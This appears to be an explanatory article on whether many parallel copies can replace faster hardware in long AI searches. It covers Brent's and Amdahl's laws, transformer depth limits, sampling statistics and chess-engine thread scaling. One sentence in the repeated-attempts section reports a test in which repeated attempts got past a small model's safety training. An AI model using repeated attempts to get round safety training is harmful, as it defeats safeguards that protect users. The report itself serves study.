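# Parallel copies or faster hardware: wall-clock time and total compute in long AI searches

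## Wall-clock time, total compute and steps that must wait

Wall-clock time is the time between the start of a computation and its result. Total compute is the number of operations performed across all machines. Parallel computing, which uses several processors at once on a single problem, can shorten wall-clock time without reducing total compute. If a search that keeps one machine busy for a month divided cleanly into 720 parts, it would take about an hour on 720 machines, for the same total compute. Long searches by AI systems, whether for a proof, a move in a game or a working program, often divide only in part because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

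The search that settled the boolean Pythagorean triples problem divided well. The problem asks whether one can colour the whole numbers with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. They used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true or show that there is none. A first solver split the problem into a million subproblems. The team then cut each subproblem into many smaller cases, billions in all, and a second solver worked through the cases of one subproblem in sequence, reusing what it had derived from earlier ones. The subproblems were independent, and a cluster of 800 cores (a core is one processing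 unit of a chip) finished them in about two days. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) gives the total processor time as 35,000 hours, which is about four years on one core.

Someone who wanted this answer sooner could rent 8,000 cores instead of 800 and hope to have it in four to five hours. Using 800 cores that were each ten times as fast would take the same time. Someone who wanted to tackle a harder problem, such as the three-colour version, for which Heule and colleagues conjecture a similar threshold, could run the original 800 cores for longer. A year would supply about 7 million core-hours, 200 times the original amount.

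More cores and faster cores look interchangeable here only because there are far more subproblems (a million) than cores (8,000). With a million cores, one for each subproblem, the run still could not end until the initial split and the slowest subproblem had finished. If the problem were divided the same way, another million cores would sit idle, while faster cores would still shorten the run.

### Work and serial depth

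The work W of an algorithm is the total number of steps it takes, which is also its running time on one processor. Its serial depth S is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, which is also its running time on an unlimited number of processors. Course notes such as the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* also call S the span, critical path length or computational depth. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so W is 1,023. Adding them in pairs, with 512 additions at once, then 256 and so on, takes 10 rounds, so S is 10.

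A run takes at least W/P, because P processors complete at most P steps at a time. It also takes at least S, however many processors there are, because the S dependent steps in a chain must run one after another. The running time is therefore at least max(W/P, S). In *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT, Chen (2025) calls the W/P limit the work law and the S limit the span law.

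Brent also proved an upper bound on the time in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), showing that P processors can always finish within S + (W − S)/P steps. To prove this, one can sort the computation into S rounds so that each step depends only on steps in earlier rounds. A round of w steps takes P processors w/P units of time, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding adds at most (P − 1)/P. Summing over all S rounds gives at most W/P + S(P − 1)/P, which equals S + (W − S)/P.

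Getting close to this takes little planning. Chen gives a similar bound, W/P + S, for any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run, and shows that such a scheduler takes at most twice as long as the best possible one. Both results leave out a good deal that slows real machines. Brent, for example, assumes that every operation takes one unit of time and ignores the time for fetching data, storing results and passing messages between processors.

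Suppose a search has W = 1,000,000 and S = 10,000. With 100 processors, the lower limit is 10,000 steps and Brent's upper bound is 10,000 + 990,000/100 = 19,900 steps, so the speedup (time on one processor divided by time on many) is between 50 and 100. The upper bound falls to 10,990 steps with 1,000 processors and 10,099 with 10,000. No number of processors can finish in fewer than 10,000 steps, so the speedup can't exceed 100. If the run on 1,000 processors takes the full 10,990 steps, they are idle about 91% of the time. Chen's rule of thumb is that W/S should be about ten times the number of processors to get nearly the full speedup from each, which here means using 10 processors.

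S depends on the algorithm, and another algorithm for the same problem may have a smaller S. For example, a formula with a million numbers and brackets nested as deeply as possible takes 999,999 operations to evaluate from the inside out, and each operation must wait for the one before. Brent showed how to rearrange any such formula so that P processors finish within 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/P steps, where n is the count of numbers in it. With 10,000 processors that comes to about 1,080 steps. This reduction in wall-clock time requires more total compute, up to ten times as many operations, so with 10 processors or fewer the guarantee is no better than plain evaluation on one. Such a rearrangement is not always possible, and complexity theorists suspect that some problems have no algorithm with a small S.

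### How many copies replace a faster machine

A machine that runs k times faster shortens every step, including those in the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. Extra machines shorten only the work that can be split among them. A copy here means one running instance of an AI system, or of any program, that works at a fixed speed. The break-even number of copies is the number needed to produce a result as soon as one copy running k times faster would.

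The fast copy needs W/k. Setting this equal to Brent's bound and solving for P gives

P = k(W − S)/(W − kS).

For the search with W = 1,000,000 and S = 10,000, the formula gives these values:

| Speed of the single fast copy | Break-even copies at normal speed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.02 (so 3 whole copies) |
| 10 times | 11 |
| 50 times | 99 |
| 90 times | 891 |
| 99 times | 9,801 |
| 100 times or more | no finite number |

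For modest speedups, copies are a nearly perfect substitute for faster hardware. The number of copies needed per unit of speedup grows slowly at first, then steeply as the speedup approaches W/S. Because the formula rests on Brent's bound, the number of copies it gives is always enough in this idealised setting. A favourable arrangement of the steps may need fewer, but never fewer than k, since P copies cannot finish in less than W/P.

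Normal copies can keep up with a single fast copy over a wide range of speeds, but not with a whole fleet of fast copies. In the example, a hundred machines, each ten times faster than normal, would finish in the time of at most 1,990 normal steps, while any fleet of normal machines would need at least 10,000.

All this is easy when W and S are known. But for most hard problems people would give an AI system, nobody knows S, and W is known only after the search succeeds.

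### A fixed problem and a growing one

Computer designers debated the same trade-off long before AI. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued for a single fast processor. He observed that for some ten years about 40% of executed instructions had been housekeeping, which meant moving and managing data. A dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and the housekeeping appeared to be sequential. He concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput to at most five to seven times the sequential rate, and that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. On the figures he cited, a single machine also gave more performance for the price. Doubling the hardware in one machine gave about four times the performance, while two processors side by side took 2.2 times the hardware and gave about 1.8 times the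 performance.

His paper has no equations. Later writers put the argument into the formula that bears his name: if a fraction s of a job is serial and the rest divides perfectly, then

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/P).

If 5 hours of a 100-hour job are serial, the job takes 5 + 95/100 = 5.95 hours on 100 processors, a speedup of 16.8. With unlimited processors it still takes 5 hours, a speedup of 20. Replacing s with S/W in Amdahl's formula gives Brent's bound. The formula is a ceiling on the speedup under Amdahl's law, which assumes nothing else can run during the serial part, but a floor under Brent's bound, which allows other work to run alongside the longest chain.

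In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, points out that Karp was in effect assuming that practical programs are at least half a percent sequential. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and their serial fractions were 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200 for such fractions.

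Gustafson's explanation was that people with a larger machine do not run the old problem on it. They refine the grid or add detail until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. He found that the serial part of his programs (loading, start-up, input and output) did not grow when he did this. If s is now the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the formula becomes

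scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)P.

If a machine with 100 processors runs for 100 hours, 5 of them serial, it does work that would take a single processor 5 + 95 × 100 = 9,505 hours. The scaled speedup is therefore about 95.

The two examples, 16.8 and 95, are consistent because the 5% is a share of the total work in the first and of the parallel running time in the second. In the second job, the serial part is 5 hours out of 9,505, or about 0.05% of the work, and Amdahl's formula with that fraction also gives 95. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the general formula for this conversion, and Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, called the laws identical and the dispute a misunderstanding. Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a given problem can finish, while Gustafson's describes how much larger a problem fits into a given time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026)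 applies this to AI agents, where Gustafson's law describes using more agents to get through more routine problems in the same time.

For long searches, Gustafson's optimism depends on how the problem grows. If a larger version has more cases to check but about the same depth, extra machines can handle the added work. They can't do so if the added work comes from longer chains of steps that must run in order. If W and S in the earlier example both grew tenfold, no number of processors could finish in fewer than 100,000 steps. Physical simulations can have this difficulty too. Amdahl had noted that the next value at a point ideally depends on its neighbours' values a short time before, and that this interval shrinks with the grid spacing, so a finer grid may also need more sequential time steps.

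In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five language-model agents on programming tasks. They found that Amdahl's law, a formula from processor design, set a clear bound on the teams' speedup. Most of the gain came on tasks made up of independent parts.

### What one copy at fixed speed means

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. The system passes the text so far through the layers of the network, obtains a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It therefore can't generate the 500th token until it has the 499th. Many chips can share the arithmetic within one pass, and they can also process many separate texts at once. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a method of the second kind, which answers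 several queries about one shared text together. This raises throughput, the total tokens per second across all the answers, but the tokens within each answer must still be generated in order.

An answer of L tokens takes L/v seconds to write at an output speed of v tokens per second. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) presents a method that starts running the first parts of a program while the model is still writing the later parts, but the lower bound on the total time still includes all of L/v.

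A copy that writes 100 tokens per second (a round figure for illustration) produces about 259 million tokens in 30 days, and each token can build on all the earlier ones still in the model's context. A thousand copies produce about 259 billion tokens in the same period, but no single line of reasoning among them is longer than about 259 million tokens. A longer line requires a faster copy or more time. Longer running time can therefore fully replace speed if someone is prepared to wait, while more copies can replace it only to the extent that the problem splits into parts that can be worked on in parallel.

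Token counts, though, measure something like W rather than the depth of the problem. A model that checks a thousand unrelated cases one after another produces a long text, but a thousand copies could check one case each. The token count is therefore only an upper limit on how much of the reasoning had to be sequential, and the real figure may be far lower.

Any long search by such systems raises two questions. The first is how many copies equal a given gain in speed, which depends on S and on the coordination overhead that Brent's bound leaves out. The second is how much computation machines of fixed speed can apply to one problem. The nominal total is the number of copies times their speed times the running time, and it is limited only by the available hardware and how long people are willing to wait. It is harder to determine how much of that computation is useful, because a large total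 can consist of a few long chains, many short ones, or the same attempt repeated.

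## Theory: dependent steps and independent attempts

A few long chains of reasoning can solve different problems than many short chains with the same total number of steps. Complexity theory deals with problems that require a long chain, and probability theory deals with what many separate attempts can achieve.

### Problems that resist parallel machines

In complexity theory, the class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for an input of size n and some fixed c. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, or about (log n)^c rounds. Adding n numbers is in NC because processors can add them in pairs, halving the count each round, so a million numbers take 20 rounds. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do all the processors' work in turn.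 Most theorists believe that some problems in P are outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

Among problems in P, the P-complete problems are the most likely to lack fast parallel algorithms. Every problem in P can be efficiently translated into any one of them. The standard example is the circuit value problem: given a diagram of logic gates and the input bits, find the output bit. Working through the gates in order takes about one simple step per gate, but nobody knows how to skip far ahead. A fast parallel algorithm for this problem would yield fast parallel algorithms for everything in P. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, the standard book on the subject, observe that algorithm designers have failed to find such an algorithm for any P-complete problem.

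Large parallel speedups are possible even if the conjecture is true. Suppose a problem of size n takes n steps on one processor and at least √n rounds on any number of processors. The problem lies outside NC, but when n is one million, parallel machines might solve it up to a thousand times faster. Membership in NC doesn't guarantee a practical speedup either, since an algorithm that needs n³ processors would need 10¹⁸ at that size.

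### How written reasoning adds depth

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pass a text through a fixed number of layers. The hardware can process all the tokens within a layer in parallel, so the serial depth of one pass does not depend on the text's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose numbers carry about log n bits can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is near the bottom of NC. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers at large scale, and they expect similar limits for any other architecture that is equally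 parallel.

Later proofs varied the precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the limit to far more bits than anyone would use in practice. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a constant number of bits, a single pass can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can compute without majority gates.

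These limits affect even some simple tasks. Combining n reorderings of five objects into one takes about log n rounds when done in pairs, but theorists conjecture that no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can do it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that a network with a fixed number of layers would in effect have to memorise a table with 120^n entries.

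A model can exceed the limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), because each new token takes another pass through the model. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Processing the finished text takes 96 serial steps, while generating it token by token takes 3,145,728 (96 × 32,768).

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the length of this reasoning affects what a transformer can solve. If the length grows only as log n, the model gains little and still cannot solve P-complete problems, assuming the usual conjectures. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and has a fixed amount of memory, which is enough for the reorderings. With polynomial length, transformers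 can solve exactly the problems in P. Li and colleagues proved that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition parallelises well, and one layer was enough for its simplest case. The other three tasks were composing permutations, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem. On these, models that answered at once needed a great many layers or failed, while models that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

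The proofs concern what a transformer with suitable weights could compute, but training may not find those weights. A model can also add depth by running its layers repeatedly instead of writing out intermediate steps. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a model that runs its layers about (log n)^k times can solve exactly the problems that majority circuits of depth (log n)^k can solve. For a problem that parallelises well, such a model could need far fewer serial steps than one that writes out each step.

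### One long chain or a vote among short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain with a majority vote among many short ones on a question about graphs, which are networks of points and links. The model must tell which of two target points is connected to a starting point, given that exactly one is. A single chain of polynomial length can explore the graph to find the answer, but if a standard conjecture about fixed-depth circuits holds, a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. Each short chain amounts to a fixed-depth circuit, and counting the votes adds only a little depth, so the whole vote is also a fixed-depth circuit.

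For longer chains, they used a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 look-ups always settle the question. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half, so a vote among such chains is no better than guessing.

Their other example has d junctions in a row, each offering a short route of length l and a long one of length 2l to the next junction. A chain with slightly more than 2ld look-ups almost always succeeds when d is large. A chain with slightly fewer than 1.5ld look-ups does barely better than chance, even though the shortest path has only ld links, because the searcher would have to guess the short route too often. The number of runs a majority vote needs to make up for the shorter chains grows exponentially with d.

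Graph connectivity, however, is in NC rather than P-complete, so processors that exchange results can solve it in few rounds. The short chains fail because they work independently and can't build on each other's results. The theorems do not apply to copies that share a record of the points they have visited.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and they count four kinds of problem as inherently serial: predicting cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a local rule), many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

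The argument for the first two relies on simulation. Rule 110, a very simple cellular automaton, and idealised billiard balls can both carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting either would be a shortcut for every problem in P. For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues construct examples in which even approximately optimal choices require serial computation. For mathematics, they note that a school word problem is a network of arithmetic operations, some of which need the results of others, much like the circuit value problem with numbers instead of bits.

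This last argument is the weakest of the four. A circuit is hard to evaluate in fewer sequential steps because one gate can feed many later gates. A word problem that uses each intermediate result only once is an ordinary formula, and Brent's method for rearranging formulas reduces its depth to about log n. P-completeness also concerns problems that grow without limit, while a school exercise may have ten steps. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which longer reasoning beat voting for the same number of tokens, but *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting did better on competition mathematics.

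Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their definition of a serial problem would be of little use if NC equaled P. Their arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel algorithm may still handle most instances that occur in practice. An approximate parallel answer may also be good enough. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle may be the exponential amount of work rather than the number of dependent steps.

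That exception covers much of what people call long searches. The known methods for finding a short proof, or values that make a logical formula true, take exponential time on the hardest problems, and much of that work can be split into separate cases, as it was for the Pythagorean triples problem. Complexity theory sets no useful general limit on the number of copies for such searches. The benefit of copies then depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how soon.

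### The time to the first success

Suppose n copies search at random for the same answer, independently, until one of them finds it. Let G(t) be the chance that a single copy is still searching at time t. The chance that all n are still searching is G(t)ⁿ, and the average time to the first success is the area under that curve:

E = ∫ G(t)ⁿ dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, used this approach to predict how much faster many copies would be than one, based on the running times of a single copy. Las Vegas algorithms are randomised algorithms that give only correct answers but take varying amounts of time.

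The simplest case is a search that makes no cumulative progress, such as drawing guesses from an enormous pool. A copy's chance of success in the next minute is the same however long it has been searching, so its running time follows an exponential distribution, G(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean. For the first success among n copies, the curve is e^(−nt/m), with mean m/n. On average, n copies are therefore n times as fast as one and use the same total compute.

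In most searches, a copy has to read the problem and work its way to a first plausible candidate before it can succeed. If this takes a fixed time t₀, the average time to success becomes t₀ + m/n. With t₀ = 1 hour and a mean search of a further 99 hours, one copy takes 100 hours. A hundred copies take 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 hours and use 199 copy-hours instead of 100. The speedup is about 50, matching Amdahl's formula for a serial share of 1%. A thousand copies take about 1.1 hours and use 1,099 copy-hours. Adding copies can't bring the time below one hour, but a single copy running 200 times as fast would finish in half an hour.

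The extra compute comes from every copy repeating the same start-up. If one copy could do it and hand the result to the other 99, the total would fall back to 100 copy-hours, but the wall-clock time would still be 1.99 hours.

Other searches have lognormal running times, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1 (in natural logarithms) and there is no start-up time, two copies are 2.09 times as fast as one, but a hundred copies are only about 19 times as fast because very short runs are rare. According to *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024), researchers have found exponential, shifted exponential (exponential plus a start-up time) and lognormal running times among solvers that start from a random candidate and improve it by small changes. The distribution therefore has to be measured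 for each kind of search before anyone can predict the speedup from a hundred copies.

Two copies could be more than twice as fast as one because a few very long runs raise the average for one copy. The effect is larger for heavy-tailed running times, where G(t) falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose G(t) = (1 + t)^(−1.5), with t in hours. One copy takes 2 hours on average, and n copies take 1/(1.5n − 1) hours, so ten copies need about 4.3 minutes and are 28 times as fast. The n-fold speedup of the exponential case, which Truchet and colleagues call the best possible, is the best only if heavy-tailed running times are excluded.

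A single copy can get most of this gain by giving up early and starting again. In the example, the success rate is highest at the start of a run, at 1.5 per hour. A copy that restarts very often would therefore need only about 40 minutes on average, and the ten copies are 9.3 times as fast as that. More generally, one machine can run n copies by switching between them in turn, so n copies can never be more than n times as fast as the best strategy for one machine, ignoring the time spent switching.

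Heavy-tailed running times occur in practice in logic solvers. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) cites earlier work in which restarts effectively removed heavy tails from search procedures and made them much faster. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) reports long-tailed or lognormal running times for one family of solvers and notes that more than n-fold speedups are possible only if restarts help, though restarts can help without such speedups. Its sequel, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022), proves that restarts help for practically every long-tailed distribution in common use.

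### Success within a number of tries

Attempts by a language model usually come to an end whether or not they succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts when p is small. That is 69 attempts for p = 1% and 693 for p = 0.1%.

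In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive this formula for parallel samples, and then derive it again for a model that revises a single answer k times. For revisions, p is the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer. They assume that p is constant and that a right answer stays right. They also multiply the formula by a maximum success rate, since a model may be unable to solve some problems at all. In this idealised setting, samples and revisions differ in the value of p and in wall-clock time, because only the samples can run in parallel.

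For any one problem, the chance of failing k times in a row falls exponentially with k. Averages over many problems fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the way p varies between problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

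This is a power law in which ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. k attempts solve most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the share left unsolved is roughly the share with p below 1/k.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of p near zero is about C·p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is close to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. They state this for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when failures are rare. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies that p has this kind of density near zero. When more of the problems are very hard, b is smaller and the failure rate falls more slowly as k grows. With a density of 1/(2√p), b is 0.5, and cutting the failures tenfold takes a hundred times as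 many attempts.

They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia family of language models had attempted many times. As the number of attempts grew, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. The power law disappears when the set contains no very hard problems. In a test of repeated attempts to get past models' safety training, every prompt succeeded against one small model within the allowed number of attempts, and the average failure rate for that model fell faster than any power law.

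Someone with only one problem to solve does not know its p and learns about it from failures. If p was initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then after k failures the chance that the next attempt works is 1/(k + 2), or about 0.1% after a thousand. The number of attempts needed has a heavy tail here too, but restarting does not remove it, because the tail comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from unlucky runs. Running n copies still makes attempts only n times as fast as running one.

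### A task of 200 dependent steps

Long tasks make p very small. If a task has 200 steps, and each step needs the correct result of the one before and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. If a checker can judge only the final result, it takes about a billion attempts to have an even chance of success. Liu and colleagues also note, in general terms, that one can guess whole chains in parallel and check them, but that the number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

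If the checker can test every step, a copy repeats each step until it is right. Each step then takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 222 tries. One copy with this checker takes about as long as a billion parallel copies without it.

Searches with checks at intermediate points fall between these extremes. In the table below, all copies start each stretch from the last result that passed a check, and they move on together when one gets the stretch right. The last column gives the number of copies needed to bring the average time to 205 steps or less.

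| Steps between checks | Average steps for one copy | Copies for an average time of 205 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 2 |
| 10 | 574 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,645 | 29 |
| 50 | 39,000 | 719 |
| 100 | 7.5 million | 140,000 |
| 200 | 283 billion | 5.3 billion |

Copies can thus make up for missing checks, but the number needed rises exponentially with the distance between checks. They can't bring the time below 200 steps, the serial depth of the task. With a check at every step, a third copy saves almost no time, while running one copy at double speed cuts its time from 222 to 111.

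Copies help more when the difficulty is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose ten of the 200 steps succeed only 1% of the time and the others succeed often enough to keep the average at 90%. With a check at every step, one copy needs about 1,200 tries. A hundred copies cut the time to that of about 206 tries, because they can all try each hard step at once.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but copies of the same model have the same weights and may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the 90% success rate could mean that the model always gets 180 of the 200 steps right and always gets the other 20 wrong. No number of copies would then finish the task, with or without checks, unless something in the attempts changed, such as the method, the instructions or the model itself. The figures can also be too pessimistic, since a model may notice and repair its own errors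 before any outside check.

The checker must also be nearly perfect. If it judges each step but lets 1% of wrong steps through, the finished chain is entirely correct about 80% of the time. If it lets 10% through, that falls to about 11%. A checker that judges only the final result has to be far stricter, because wrong results far outnumber right ones. Even if it passed only one wrong result in a million, it would still accept about 1,400 wrong answers for every right one. A program that verifies formal proofs might meet that standard, but a test suite with a few gaps would not, and running more copies with such a test suite would only produce wrong answers sooner.

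## Experiments with chess, Go and logic solvers

Chess programs allow a clean test of how far more processors can replace a faster one. A tester can change the thinking time, the number of processors or the program itself, keep the rest fixed, and play thousands of games to see what the change is worth. The usual measure is the Elo rating. A player rated D points above the opponent should score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

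points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 70 points means a score of about 60%, and a lead of 200 points means about 76%.

### Why alpha-beta search is hard to split

A chess program picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest reply. If each side has 40 possible moves, looking ahead one move for each side gives 1,600 positions. Suppose the program examines all 40 replies to its first move and finds that the strongest leaves it half a pawn ahead. Once it finds a reply to its second move that leaves it less than half a pawn ahead, it can reject that move and skip the remaining replies. This is called a cutoff, and the method is called alpha-beta search. If the program tries its best move first, and the strongest reply to every other move first, it examines 40 replies to the best move and one to each of the other 39, for a total of 79 positions.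 In deeper searches with such an ordering, the number of positions falls to roughly twice the square root of the full number.

Each cutoff depends on an earlier result. If 40 threads (streams of instructions, normally one per core) each examined one of the 40 moves at the same time, none would have the half-pawn figure to compare with, so each would have to examine all 40 replies. Together they would examine 1,600 positions but finish only about twice as fast as one thread that examines 79.

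Making the threads wait avoids this waste. They could first divide the 40 replies to the first move among themselves, then examine one reply to each of the other 39 moves, which would take as long as examining two positions. Young Brothers Wait, the standard method for many years, lets threads start on the other moves in a position only after the first move has a value. In real searches, threads still waste work or sit idle because the first move is often not the best and some branches take much longer than others.

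Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, now uses a simpler method called Lazy SMP. All threads search the same position from the start and store their results in a shared table. Small timing differences lead them into different parts of the search, where each can use the others' results. Participants in the forum discussion *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments* disagreed about whether this was an improvement. One developer got better results from Young Brothers Wait in his own program. Another replied that when Stockfish used the older method, it beat Komodo, which used Lazy SMP, on one core but lost badly on 16 to 32 cores, and that Stockfish began to win on many cores after it switched. That record favours Lazy SMP, though the programs also changed in other ways between those matches.

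*Elo gain by core doubling* (fastgm, 2020) timed Stockfish 11 as it searched from the opening position to a nominal depth of 28. The search took 23.8 seconds on one thread and 9.4 seconds on 64. The 64 threads examined positions at 60 times the rate, but they examined 24 times as many before reaching that depth, so the search was only 2.5 times as fast.

This makes the 64 threads look worse than they are. The test covers only one position, and a Lazy SMP search with many threads searches more widely at the same nominal depth, so it misses less. In another test, fastgm, in *Stockfish 8*, matched one thread against four threads that had a quarter of the time. The single thread searched 2.3 levels deeper on average but was only 18 points stronger, so games are needed to measure how much the extra threads add to playing strength.

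### Threads against thinking time

The fairest test gives one side P threads and the other side one thread with P times the thinking time. Both sides then have the same total compute, so any difference in strength comes from splitting the search. In fastgm's matches of 3,000 games each, two threads were 6 points weaker than one thread with double the time. Kai Laskos, another forum member, converted these deficits into speed using how much strength doubling the time added in similar games. By this estimate, two threads were 1.91 times as fast as one, and four threads were 3.52 times as fast.

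The Stockfish developers report a similar test of eight threads in *Useful data*, a page of the project's wiki. In games with 60 seconds per side and 0.6 seconds added per move, eight threads beat one thread by 179 rating points. One thread with eight times as much time beat one thread with the normal time by 218. The developers' figure of 82% efficiency is the ratio of these rating gains, not of speeds. Eight times the time is three doublings, and 82% of that is about 2.5 doublings, or a speedup of about 5.5. The actual speedup is probably a little lower, since the first doublings bring more points than the later ones.

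A forum member noticed that the speedups for two and four threads both fit Amdahl's law with about 4.5% of the work serial. If that held for more threads, 64 threads would be about 17 times as fast as one, and the speedup could never exceed 22. Later measurements in *Useful data* show larger speedups than this. The developers gave each side a budget of positions instead of a clock and adjusted the budgets until the two sides were equally strong. In the longest games tested, 64 threads needed about twice as many positions as one thread, which amounts to a speedup of 32.

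The penalty was larger in shorter games, so the program's serial share shrinks as the search grows, much as Gustafson found for physical simulations. The developers extrapolated this trend to the much longer searches of computer championships and estimated efficiencies of 80% or more even with over 300 threads, though they called this a leap of faith.

| Threads | Speed of a single thread of equal strength |
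|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 times |
| 4 | 3.52 times |
| 8 | about 5.5 times |
| 64 | about 32 times, in positions searched |

In fairly long games, about 64 threads are thus needed to match a processor 32 times as fast. Counting positions does not account for the fact that each thread may run more slowly when many share a memory. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) records a change to Stockfish that lets threads share statistics for correcting their evaluations. With 256 threads on a machine whose memory has several separate regions, sharing across all the regions cut the number of positions per second by 40%. Keeping a separate table for each region cut it by 6%, which the developers accepted because better play apparently made up for it.

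More recent programs seem to use threads at least as well. In *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, Grant (2024) found that at one second per move, doubling the cores was almost as good as doubling the time for Torch, a program he helps develop.

### What another doubling is worth

Doubling a program's thinking time adds fewer rating points the longer the program already thinks. *Doubling of time control*, by fastgm, measured eight doublings in a row for the chess engine Komodo 9.3. The first doubling added 144 points and the last added 51. In total, the engine gained 766 points from 256 times the thinking time.

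The Elo gain from doubling the threads declines in a similar way, which could be due to the search itself or to poor coordination between threads. The next table compares the thread doublings in *Elo gain by core doubling* with the time doublings in *time odds matches* (2021), both for Stockfish 11.

| Doubling | Gain from threads | Gain from time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 91 | 88 |
| 2 to 4 | 81 | 81 |
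| 4 to 8 | 66 | 74 |
| 8 to 16 | 49 | 54 |
| 16 to 32 | 46 | |
| 32 to 64 | 47 | |
| 64 to 128 | 14 | |

Most of the decline up to 16 threads seems to come from the search itself, since it also appears when one thread gets more time. The comparison somewhat favors the multi-thread games, because they began at about 0.2 seconds per move and the single-thread games at one second, and an extra doubling is usually worth more when the starting time is shorter. The last step is weak evidence about Lazy SMP, because the processor had only 64 cores, and running two threads on each core raised the number of positions per second by about half.

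Draws also reduce the measured gains, because when two strong programs start from a balanced position, even a clearly better search may find no way to win. Stockfish 14 gained only 38, 35, 15 and 24 points from four successive doublings, with draw rates of 83 to 89%, while the much weaker Fruit 2.1 gained between 112 and 124 from each. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Jouni played 100-game matches between two recent versions of Stockfish without prepared openings, and 98% of the games were drawn at one minute per side and 100% at two minutes. A participant in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) concluded that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed.

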